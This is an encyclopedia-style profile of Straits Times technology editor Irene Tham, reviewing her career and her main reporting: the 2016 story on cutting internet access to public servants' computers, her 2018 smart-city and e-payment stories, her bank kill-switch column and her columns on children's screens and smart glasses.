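# Irene Tham: technology editor and columnist at The Straits Times

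## Her career as published profiles record it

Irene Tham is the technology editor of The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper. She has covered technology since 1999 and joined the paper in 2007. She oversees its technology coverage, reports stories and writes regular columns on how technology is changing the world.

The Straits Times first appeared in 1845 and now publishes in print and online. Singapore Press Holdings (SPH), a media group, published the paper for most of Tham's time there. According to Infopedia's *The Straits Times*, SPH also had businesses in book publishing, radio, television, real estate and education. In 2021 SPH's media business became a separate company, SPH Media, which owns the paper today.

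A technology editor runs a newspaper's technology coverage, which usually means deciding which stories the reporters pursue and editing what they write. Tham has continued to report in that role, writing news stories as well as columns.

### From CNET to The Straits Times

Tham began her career at CNET, an American technology news site, reporting on technology developments in Asia. She then spent a few years in Singapore with Fairfax Business Media, an Australian publisher, covering technology management and business issues. Only one of her four biographies, the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Irene Tham*, mentions the Fairfax job. The other three list The Straits Times directly after CNET, probably for brevity. She held the two earlier jobs sometime between 1999 and 2007, but no biography gives the year she moved from one to the other.

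Fairfax's Asian business served a trade readership. An announcement on the technology blog SCCyberworld, *Asia's top ICT organizations named at* (2012), identifies it as the publisher of MIS Asia and a co-manager of awards for corporate and government IT projects. Tham had left five years earlier, so the announcement doesn't show what she did there.

She joined The Straits Times as a technology reporter and became tech editor at some point in the nine years before 8 June 2016, assuming a blog that reposted her stories copied the bylines faithfully. The blog has "Tech Editor" in her byline on a story she wrote alone, dated 8 June, and on *PM Lee Hsien Loong* (Yong and Tham, 2016), dated 10 June, which reported the prime minister's defence of a new government security policy. She still held the post on 17 July 2025, when Lai (2025), in *Straits Times Journalists Win Four Singapore Press Club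 Awards*, called her the paper's tech editor. The prizes Lai reported included one for her commentary.

In March 2017, The Straits Times (2017) listed her among 19 staff named for "Fast Forward: Disruption and the Singapore Economy", which won best cross-media story of the year at SPH's annual awards.

Readers searching for her articles may confuse her with Tham Yuen-C, a colleague with the same surname. Tham Yuen-C is a political correspondent who has also covered technology, according to the Reuters Institute's *Yuen-C Tham*.

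### Her beats and event biographies

Most public information about Tham's career comes from short biographies on the websites of conferences and journalism organisations. Speakers or their employers usually supply these texts, and organisers reuse them with small changes. Three of the four biographies of Tham share whole sentences, including one that says CNET was "bought over" by CBS Interactive. Their agreement on 1999 and 2007 therefore counts as one account, most likely hers or her newspaper's, rather than three. That is good enough for dates of employment, which she and the paper would know.

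The only profile with a firm year is the Women's Forum's *Irene Tham*, from the organisation's 2019 Asia meeting. It lists her subjects as data privacy, cybersecurity, telecoms, e-payments and smart cities (the use of sensors and data to run urban services). Two of her front-page exclusives from the previous year covered a single e-payment system for 12,000 food stalls and a trial of street lamps fitted with sensors.

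The National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists, gives nearly the same list but leaves out e-payments. TechLaw.Fest, a Singapore conference on law and technology, lists topics "from data privacy and cyber security to artificial intelligence and smart cities", with no mention of telecoms or e-payments. Neither biography is dated, and a law conference has its own reasons to mention AI when introducing a speaker, so the difference may not reflect a shift in her beat towards AI. Both biographies mention SPH's Story of the Year award for her June 2016 report on public servants' computers, so they were written after that report.

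The most recent version of her biography comes from the Global Inclusive Growth Summit, an event of the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. It names Ziff Davis as the owner of CNET, which Ziff Davis bought in 2024. It lists no beats and describes her as overseeing the paper's coverage and writing columns, while the older texts describe a reporter and her subjects. This change in emphasis does not show when she was promoted, since she had been tech editor for at least eight years by then.

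## Her news reporting and the 2016 story on public servants' internet access

On 8 June 2016 The Straits Times ran a front-page story by Tham under the headline "Public servants' computers to have no Net access". The story disclosed an unannounced government plan to remove direct internet access from public servants' work computers from May 2017. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, whose visit to Myanmar was reported on the same page, answered reporters' questions about the plan before the trip ended.

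### What she reported

In *Singapore public servants' computers to have no Internet access next year*, Tham (2016) wrote that a memo was going out to all ministries, government agencies and statutory boards (public bodies that run particular services outside the ministries). The Jakarta Post republished the article the same day. The change would affect all of the public service's computers, about 100,000 in total. The Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), then in charge of government information technology, was leading the work and had begun trials with some of its own employees as early as April. Those employees could browse the web only on their own phones and tablets, which had no access to government e-mail, or on separate terminals if their work required it.

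She wrote that the purpose was to plug possible leaks from work e-mail and shared documents at a time of heightened security threats. A day later, David Koh, chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, explained how such leaks can happen. An attacker e-mails an employee a link, and clicking it installs malicious software (malware) on a computer that can reach government files. The attacker then sends the files out over the same internet connection. Removing web access from that computer closes a common route for malware to get in and files to get out, though e-mail still gets through.

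Tham's only attribution for the memo was "The Straits Times has learnt", a phrase newspapers use for information from an unnamed source. She used a similar phrase for a detail about forwarding e-mail. GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government* described her source as a leaked document, but she did not write whether she had read the memo or heard about it from someone who had. The one official she quoted, an IDA spokesman, said that the government regularly reviewed its IT measures to make its network more secure, which neither confirmed nor denied the story. Aloysius Cheang of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, called the move a return to the 1990s, and an unnamed teacher described using the internet to prepare worksheets and tests. On the morning of publication, readers therefore had to trust the newspaper for the central facts.

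### From IDA's confirmation to Parliament

By late afternoon, IDA had told the news agency AFP in writing that it had begun removing internet access from some officers' work computers and would do the same for everyone else over a year, according to Inquirer's *Singapore blocking Internet access on government computers* (2016). An IDA spokesperson clarified in a reply to the Singapore news site Mothership that officers could still go online on personal devices or on ones their agencies issued, as Tan (2016) reported in *IDA says S'pore "public officers can still surf online"*.

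The story reached foreign media within hours. In *Singapore to cut off internet access for government workers*, Liang (2016) of the Associated Press reported IDA's confirmation, credited The Straits Times with the figure of 100,000 computers, and described a "furor on social media". Many of the complaints concerned efficiency, but some people who knew the field also doubted that the policy would work. In *Puzzling to cut Internet access from public servants in Singapore*, Alfred Siew (2016), a former technology correspondent at Tham's paper, pointed out that hackers favour e-mail, which the plan left open. He also expected frustrated staff to find workarounds that would create greater risks.

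Tham collected reactions for the next day's paper. An academic wanted exceptions for officers whose jobs depended on the internet. A security company executive said that only the most sensitive networks, such as those for defence and utilities, worked this way. Two employees of statutory boards expected the change to make their work harder. Koh argued the government's case in the same article.

Lee spoke to reporters in Yangon on 9 June. Charissa Yong, reporting from Yangon, and Tham published an article on his remarks the next day. He called the move "absolutely necessary" but conceded that it would slow public servants down. He said security officials had pressed for it and the government had put it off for as long as it could. He had used separate computers for e-mail and browsing since the start of the year and described the arrangement as "inconvenient but it's doable". He said he "was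 surprised" when he read the front-page story, and that the public reaction showed the government might not have explained itself well enough. The article also carried Koh's statement that 16 attacks had got past government firewalls in the previous year without causing damage. AFP's *Singapore PM defends government Internet blockage* (2016) reported Lee's defence for foreign readers and described a "huge backlash" to the original report.

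Tham stayed with the subject for at least another month, and two of her later reports partly show how she works. In "One wrong click, and hacker is in", published on 12 June, she explained a network's defences in order. A firewall filters at best half of all malware, because it works well only on known malware. "Sandboxing" opens a suspicious program in a restricted zone where it cannot read the computer's other data. More advanced tools monitor for programs trying to contact the hackers who control them. She then turned to the weaknesses of internet separation itself. Isolated computers still need software updates, and an intruder can plug in a USB drive. The report is clear for a general reader and doesn't oversell the policy. However, every expert she quoted except Koh worked for a company that sells security products.

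The other report came from Parliament on 12 July. Two members had asked Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, whether the government had considered "more elegant solutions". Tham reported that the minister said it had but "did not elaborate".

### Two objections to the story

Mothership placed under its headline a complaint that the Straits Times article "gave the impression of an Internet cut-off". The complaint came from the IDA spokesperson, in the same reply that contained the clarification about other devices. Tan, who wrote the Mothership piece, said only that the article had left the site "a little confused", partly over whether "public servants" included staff in the ministries. (IDA told him it did.)

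Tham's original story does not support the complaint. Her headline and opening sentence were about computers, and her sixth paragraph mentioned the phones, tablets and dedicated terminals that the spokesperson later cited as a correction. Readers understandably got the wrong idea, though, because she described those devices while explaining IDA's trial and did not say explicitly that the rest of the public service would have them too. She also called the plan an "Internet blockade". In the American magazine Fortune, Addady (2016) began *Singapore Is Taking Internet Access Away From Its Public Servants* by saying that public servants would no longer be able to use the internet for work, and then listed the ways they could. Tham made a similar mistake on 9 June, when she wrote that "all public servants" would be "cut off from the Internet", and IDA's complaint fits that sentence better than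 anything in her original story.

In *How IDA (& The Straits Times) blew it* (2016), a blogger objected that Tham had relied on a memo and "doesn't even quote" it. The blogger agreed with the policy but thought she had framed it as backward, and cited Cheang's remark about the 1990s as proof.

The point about the memo is correct. A reporter may withhold a document's wording to protect its source, but Tham gave no reason, and TODAY, another Singapore newspaper, quoted a staff memo on the subject the next day. The omission did not make the main facts wrong. IDA confirmed the separation, the trial and the one-year timetable within hours, and a week later Global Voices' *Singapore Plans to Pull the Plug on Internet Access for Public Servants* (2016) attributed the figure of 100,000 computers to IDA as well.

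Two details in Tham's story needed correcting. She had written that the change would affect "all" public service computers, and had used a teacher to illustrate the disruption. On 9 June, IDA and the education ministry confirmed that the policy did not apply to teachers, who were on a separate network. Either "all" was too broad, or the 100,000 computers never included those in schools and the teacher was a poor example. The memo's exact words might have settled both points.

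She had also written that public servants could forward work e-mail to private accounts. According to Out-Law's *Plans to curb public sector internet access in Singapore*, the BBC reported IDA as saying they could not. The rule that emerged over the following days allowed officers to forward only unclassified work e-mail, and Tham used this narrower wording in her follow-ups.

Some observers blamed IDA more than the newspaper for the uproar. The diplomat Bilahari Kausikan called the agency's announcement one of the worst pieces of public communication he had seen. The blogger replied, fairly, that IDA had never made a proper announcement because Tham's story came out first.

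### The award and the later history of the policy

The government kept to its plan. In *Singapore's Internet cutoff*, Cher (2016) quoted IDA's managing director, Jacqueline Poh, promising a year of workshops and feedback sessions to help agencies adjust. Malaysiakini reported Lee as saying that half of all public agencies had started the separation by October 2016.

In March 2017, while that work was still under way, Tham's article won Story of the Year at the annual awards of SPH's English/Malay/Tamil Media group, the division that included The Straits Times. The Straits Times' *The best of 2016* (2017) called the article a scoop and reprinted the front page. The award was in-house, so her story was not judged against work from rival newsrooms.

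Agencies finished the separation in 2017, a month ahead of schedule, according to *Our Journey*, a timeline by GovTech, the government's technology agency. In 2018 the government temporarily extended the measure to public healthcare institutions after hackers stole data on 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group.

The government began to let most officers back online in November 2020. The replacement system, Secure Internet Surfing, opens web pages in an isolated container so that malware on a page cannot interact directly with government systems, which allows officers to browse on their work laptops. The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020) reported that 108,000 of the 146,000 public servants would move to the new system, while 18,000 who handled classified information would keep a separate device. The other 20,000 were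 not under internet separation, which is further evidence that Tham's "all" had been too broad.

In 2016 Yaacob had told Parliament that ministries which separated their computers early had not become less effective. GovTech's later *Secure Internet Surfing*, however, describes the policy as a "last-resort measure" that "impeded productivity". The public servants in Tham's follow-up had predicted much the same, and Lee had conceded it. GovTech defends the policy on the grounds that no mature alternative existed at the time.

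### Two front-page stories from 2018

Tham's byline was "Tech Editor" in 2016 and 2019, but "Senior Tech Correspondent" on her stories about the street-lamp trial and the food-stall payment system, the two exclusives mentioned in the Women's Forum profile. She may therefore not have held the editor's post continuously.

The street-lamp story appeared in The Sunday Times, the paper's Sunday edition, on 8 April 2018. Lee had mentioned the project briefly in a speech the previous August. Tham reported the details, using tender documents and information GovTech had given interested contractors at a private meeting the week before. GovTech planned to fit lamp posts in Geylang and the one-north business park with cameras and sensors in a trial starting early in 2019. It might eventually extend this to more than 100,000 lamp posts. The equipment would measure temperature and rainfall, help driverless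 cars work out their position, and detect e-scooters travelling above 15km/h on footpaths. Software would also estimate the race, gender and age of passers-by and match their faces against a database.

Tham used the same method here as in 2016, but with firmer sourcing. She identified the documents, and a GovTech spokesman discussed the trial on the record. She gave less room to privacy. She wrote that Singaporeans and experts generally welcomed the plan, though some had privacy concerns, and she quoted one sales manager on the intrusiveness of surveillance.

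Others soon took that worry further. Within a week, Daily Sabah's *Singapore to test facial recognition on lampposts stoking privacy fears* (2018) quoted a security lecturer who thought the possible scale of facial recognition would set the network apart from those in London or New York. In a Straits Times commentary, *Living in the gaze of the Smart Nation*, Kuah (2018) argued that people who cannot tell whether the state is watching them start to police themselves, and that this would discourage the risk-taking Singapore wanted from its innovators. In October, Tham reported that the engineering group ST Engineering had won the S$7.5 million contract. Her language had sharpened by then, and she now described the "wide range of data" in her first story as "citizen surveillance data".

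The government never built the nationwide network. In *Update on Lamppost as a Platform Project*, a minister's written reply to Parliament, Teo (2023) concluded that a large-scale rollout was impractical because mobile sensors had become cheaper and more flexible than fixed ones. The trial did leave agencies with systems for sharing sensor data.

The profile also mentions an exclusive on electronic payments. On 13 September 2018, Tham (2018) reported that the government had appointed NETS, a payments company owned by three Singapore banks, to bring a single system to all 12,000 stalls at hawker centres (open-air food courts), canteens and coffee shops. But officials had announced the appointment the day before, and she quoted their statement, so the profile may refer to an earlier story or may use "exclusive" loosely.

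Tham added the terms of the deal and the stallholders' side of it. One terminal would accept about 20 kinds of payment, including cards and phone apps. For three years, stallholders would pay no rent for it, and the government would cover the 0.5 per cent transaction fee. Tham reported in both of her articles that day that NETS had not decided what it would charge after that. She interviewed a baker who had three payment codes on his counter and no space for a fourth, and a noodle seller who said many hawkers preferred cash because they had to pay their suppliers in it. A consultant she spoke to suggested a similar scheme for the suppliers.

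The scheme launched in June 2019, according to *Hawkers Go Digital*, a fact sheet from IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator. Enterprise Singapore's *Government subsidy under Hawkers Go Digital programme extended for another year* reported that more than 11,500 stallholders were taking electronic payments through NETS by late 2024. They handled S$60 million in August 2024, up from S$45 million a year earlier. Tham's first articles had left open what hawkers would do once they had to pay the full cost. Six years later, that was still not fully known because the government was still subsidising the scheme.

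## Her commentary on bank kill switches and on artificial intelligence

Tham's prize-winning commentary *What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill?*, published on 16 December 2024, was also about electronic payments. She asked how a man could lose S$3,000 after telling his bank to freeze his money. She found that Singapore's banks did not agree on what a freeze should cover. The Malaysian newspaper The Star also ran the column.

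### The kill switch and Giro

A kill switch lets bank customers freeze their accounts and cards if they suspect that someone else has their login details. They can activate it in the bank's app, on its website or by calling a hotline. Singapore's banks introduced the feature after phishing attacks cost about 790 OCBC customers S$13.7 million in December 2021 and January 2022, an average of more than S$17,000 each. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, worked with the banks' association on a package of safeguards due by 31 October 2022, according to Fintech News Singapore. The package also included a default limit of S$5,000 or less on online transfers.

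Giro, a direct debit system that lets people pay their bills automatically, is much older, dating from 1984. A customer authorises an organisation, such as the tax authority, to collect payments from a bank account without asking each time.

More recently, users of Grab, Wise and YouTrip have also been able to use Giro to top up their e-wallets, which are apps that hold money for spending and transfers. A thief gains nothing by triggering a Giro payment to the tax authority, but one who controls someone's e-wallet can draw money from the linked bank account and send it on to a stranger. The bank will not ask the customer to approve the top-up. For this reason, Tham called Giro "the weakest link in the e-wallet payment chain".

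### How the customer lost his money

In October 2024, a criminal used stolen login details to take over a man's online financial accounts and his e-SIM, the digital version of a phone's SIM card. With the e-SIM, the criminal could receive the man's one-time passwords. The man had used the same login details for several accounts, which made the takeover easier.

He called his bank, POSB, which belongs to the bank DBS, and asked it to freeze his cards and savings. The freeze did not cover Giro. A day later the criminal still topped up the man's Wise e-wallet from his POSB account and sent a total of S$3,000 to an unknown account overseas. The man found out too late to stop it.

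POSB told the newspaper that nobody had hacked the customer's bank account. That may well be true. The thief had the wallet, which already had permission to draw on the account, so there was no need to get into the account itself.

The bank's switch was only one of the weak points. Tham reported that the telecoms regulator was investigating StarHub, whose Giga brand supplied the e-SIM, for failing to verify the identity of people asking to move their e-SIMs to another phone. A better kill switch would have saved the S$3,000 but not prevented the takeover.

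Tham did not name the victim, who she understood had signed a non-disclosure agreement with POSB and Giga. She acknowledged that it was not clear whether POSB had told him that Giro would keep running, or whether he had asked to keep it so that his salary and bills would not be disrupted. If he had knowingly chosen to keep it, his case would be weaker evidence that the switch misleads customers. Tham thought it more likely that he did not know Giro would keep running, which fits his request to freeze everything.

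### Two kinds of kill switch

Tham's main finding was that the kill switch cut off Giro in both directions at OCBC, Citibank and HSBC, so customers could neither pay bills nor receive salaries through it, while Giro kept working at DBS, POSB, UOB, Standard Chartered and Maybank. Some of the banks did not explain on their websites which services the switch affected. The banks' guidance supports part of this. Citibank lists outgoing Giro transfers among the transactions that stop, and OCBC has said that its switch disables "even recurring or pre-arranged fund transfers".

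This is a serious flaw in an emergency feature. People use a kill switch when they do not know how much a thief can access, and they cannot be expected to study its exceptions at that moment.

A DBS spokeswoman defended the bank's version, called Safety Switch, saying it left existing Giro arrangements and incoming transfers alone by default because blocking them would disrupt regular payments and salaries. Customers could still ask the bank to cut all their Giro links.

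MAS said it expected banks to let customers promptly disable online access and "outward payment transfers". It also expected banks to tell customers which functions would keep working and let them disable those too. MAS did not make clear whether a Giro top-up counts as an outward transfer. If it does, five banks were falling short. Otherwise, a bank could leave Giro on by default and still meet MAS's expectations, as long as it told customers and let them disable it. The fault Tham had found would then lie mostly in the banks' explanations to customers.

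### Her two remedies

Tham proposed that MAS either require every bank to include Giro in its kill switch or stop e-wallets from using Giro for top-ups. Her closing line, that Giro "should not be thrown into the modern e-wallet mix", suggests she preferred the second option.

She conceded that the first remedy would be inconvenient. Customers who froze their accounts would have to find other ways to receive salaries and pay taxes, school fees, town council charges and insurance premiums. She sympathised with the banks that had left Giro running, asking who would want to set up new payment methods with so many organisations.

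That drawback is probably smaller than she allowed. OCBC Bank says it reinstates a customer's Giro arrangements once staff deactivate the switch, so the customer doesn't have to set them up again. Payments that fall due during the freeze are the remaining problem, and Citibank advises customers to contact the businesses concerned to avoid late fees. A rule could also cover only outgoing Giro payments, which would have protected the POSB customer's savings without interrupting his salary.

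Her second remedy would not affect ordinary bill payments. Users could still top up their wallets by credit or debit card or through PayNow, an instant transfer service, and every bank's kill switch already stops those top-ups. This remedy targets this particular theft more precisely than her first, but it would not make the switches uniform. Customers of five banks could still be surprised to see other Giro payments leaving a "frozen" account.

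Tham observed that most customers would not think to ask for Giro to be disabled, and took this as a reason for MAS to set a standard. It is at least as good a reason for a simpler option, which is to make the bank ask customers whether they want Giro disabled. A single question on the hotline or in the app would let them weigh the risk against the missed bills themselves, though it would add a decision at a stressful moment.

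Tham argued that the potential losses were growing because the law now let e-wallets handle much more money. In 2023 Singapore amended its Payment Services Act, with these results:

| Limit on an e-wallet | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum balance | S$5,000 | S$20,000 |
| Maximum flow in a year | S$30,000 | S$100,000 |

The annual limit matters more for a theft like this one, because a thief who sends money on as soon as it arrives never builds up a large balance. The change did not cause the S$3,000 loss, which would have fitted within the old limits, but Tham's point was about how much a future victim could lose.

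The higher balance limit creates a separate danger that neither of her remedies would address. Freezing a bank account does not freeze money already in an e-wallet, which can now hold four times as much as before. A customer in the same position would need to freeze the wallet too.

The column's main weakness as an argument for new rules is that it relies on one victim's case. Tham showed clearly how the loss could happen, but gave no figures for how often thieves used Giro top-ups this way.

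### Giro since the column

ScamShield's *Kill Switch*, a page from Singapore's official anti-scam service, lists Giro among the transfers that the feature blocks and names no exceptions. But parts of its text match OCBC's and Citibank's almost word for word, and it mentions PayAll, a Citibank service, so it probably describes two of the switches that already cut off Giro in 2024. It is not evidence that DBS or the others have since changed theirs. A POSB customer who relied on the page could make the same mistake as the man in Tham's column.

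The rules on Giro came under review in 2026 for a different reason. In February, several parents discovered that a chain of student care centres had charged them twice through Giro for that month's fees. Chiang (2026), in *MAS, banks to tighten GIRO safeguards after double-charging incidents*, reported that MAS was working with the banks and their association on stronger protections. Alvin Tan, a minister of state who sits on the MAS board, told Parliament on 8 April that they were considering monthly limits on the amount and number of Giro transactions, closer monitoring, and better checks on the organisations that collect money. He said some improvements might come soon, but those requiring changes to banks' systems would take longer.

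Customers could already limit the size of a single Giro payment. Shawn Loh, a member of Parliament, pointed out that this does not stop repeated deductions, and asked for optional limits on the total each organisation could take in a billing period. Another member, Gho Sze Kee, cited Britain's direct debit scheme, which gives customers advance notice of payments and immediate refunds for errors. Tan replied that some banks in Singapore offered "GIRO on demand", which requires customers to authorise each deduction.

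Some of these measures would also help against the kind of theft Tham described, because double charging and the Wise top-ups both exploited a permission the customer gave once. A monthly limit on the Wise link could have capped the loss. Approval for each deduction would have helped less if the bank had sent the request to the victim's phone number, which the thief controlled.

Chiang did not link the review to Tham's column, kill switches or e-wallets, and the measures Tan listed included neither of Tham's remedies. Tan also said that errors and misuse of Giro had been uncommon. The Consumers Association of Singapore received only 10 complaints about unauthorised Giro deductions between January 2025 and mid-March 2026, though people whose money has been stolen are more likely to go to their bank or the police.

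### The Singapore Press Club award

On 16 July 2025 the Singapore Press Club (2025) gave Tham its first Tech Journalism Award, which IBM sponsored. The club had added prizes for technology, finance and health journalism that year. In its citation, the club praised her for examining the kill switch's limits and what they meant for scam victims, and described her work as a blend of "investigative insights and social commentary".

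Unlike the in-house prize she had won for her 2016 story, this award came from a club that also honoured journalists from Mediacorp, Nikkei Asia, The Edge Singapore and Business Insider that evening. The announcement does not name the other contenders for the technology prize, so it is hard to judge how strong the competition was. Photographs from the Singapore Press Club (2026) ceremony show that the club kept the category the following year with a new sponsor, the technology company Bitdeer.

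Tham told Lai that people wrongly imagine technology reporters "play with cool gadgets". She said tech journalism "exists at the intersection of multiple disciplines" and that its task is to explain the promise and dangers of new developments to everyone. Her kill switch column fits that description well, because to explain one S$3,000 loss she had to cover a telecoms company's identity checks, the workings of a payment system from 1984 and a recent change in the law.

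### Children's screens and AI glasses

The Singapore Press Club's citation also named her column "Note to parents: Your child's screen addiction is about to get worse". According to the club, Tham warned that children's attachment to screens was becoming a harder problem, especially with the rise of immersive technology.

Parents have limited control over products designed to hold a child's attention, and the government has since turned to the companies. Koh (2026), in *Measures rolled out in S’pore to keep online users, including teens, safe*, reported that the government would introduce legislation in early 2027 to support safety features for teenagers on social media, using age checks. The features under consideration include a daily time limit and restrictions on autoplay, infinite scroll and messages from strangers. These would address familiar social media habits more than the immersive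 devices that concerned Tham.

In *Shady shades* (24 November 2025), Tham argued that voyeurs and scammers could use smart glasses to harm people. Her main example was Meta's glasses, which the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica makes under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. The frames contain speakers, microphones and a camera, and the wearer can ask a built-in AI system for directions or information about the surroundings.

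Tham opened with a New York influencer who was five minutes into a bikini wax when she noticed that the beautician was wearing smart glasses. The beautician said that they were prescription glasses and had no power, but the influencer said in a TikTok video that she could not stop wondering whether the beautician was filming her.

The story suggests that people near the glasses may be unable to tell whether they are being recorded, which is a harm in itself, but it does not establish that anyone recorded anything. Kuah had raised a similar concern about the street-lamp cameras. The danger here comes from the hidden camera and would be much the same without the AI.

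Tham cited sales figures to show that the issue was becoming more pressing. EssilorLuxottica had said in February 2025 that it had sold two million Ray-Ban Meta glasses since October 2023, and it aimed to make 10 million Meta glasses a year by the end of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint found that global shipments of smart glasses had more than doubled in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many owners misuse the glasses, but she was right that sales were rising. EssilorLuxottica later reported sales of more than seven million AI glasses for 2025, according to Esquire Singapore's *EssilorLuxottica and Meta's Brand New Eyes*.

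Better evidence of misuse came after her column. Hummel (2026), in *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that videos were appearing online of people who said they had not known they were being filmed. In August, the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) supported the DW report's concern about women, warning of recording without consent and other violations of privacy.

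Teo Tee Hui, a senior lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), cited the smart glasses' value to people with visual impairments, according to SUTD's *Smart glasses launch sparks privacy concerns* (2026). But he shared Tham's concern about discreet recording, and added that sending the data to the cloud could expose users to privacy breaches. People can also film others secretly with a phone, but a phone is easier to notice because its owner usually has to point it at someone.

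Tham's warning appeared about five months before Meta's glasses went on sale in Singapore on 20 April 2026, so most of her readers were unlikely to have encountered them yet. Siew (2026), in *Meta AI glasses with Ray-Ban, Oakley to arrive in Singapore*, noted that people who had bought a pair abroad had struggled to get the AI features to work locally.

Joan Pereira, a member of Parliament, had asked whether the government would regulate AI glasses, given concerns that contractors overseas might review what they recorded. Shortly before the launch, the digital development ministry replied in MDDI's *Regulation of Sale and use of Smart Glasses With AI Capabilities* (2026) that existing safeguards applied, and that organisations offering the glasses had to comply with Singapore's data protection law. That reply addresses what a company such as Meta does with a recording, whereas the woman in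 Tham's example was worried about the person wearing the glasses. After the launch, the media and telecoms regulator said that it would monitor the risks closely.
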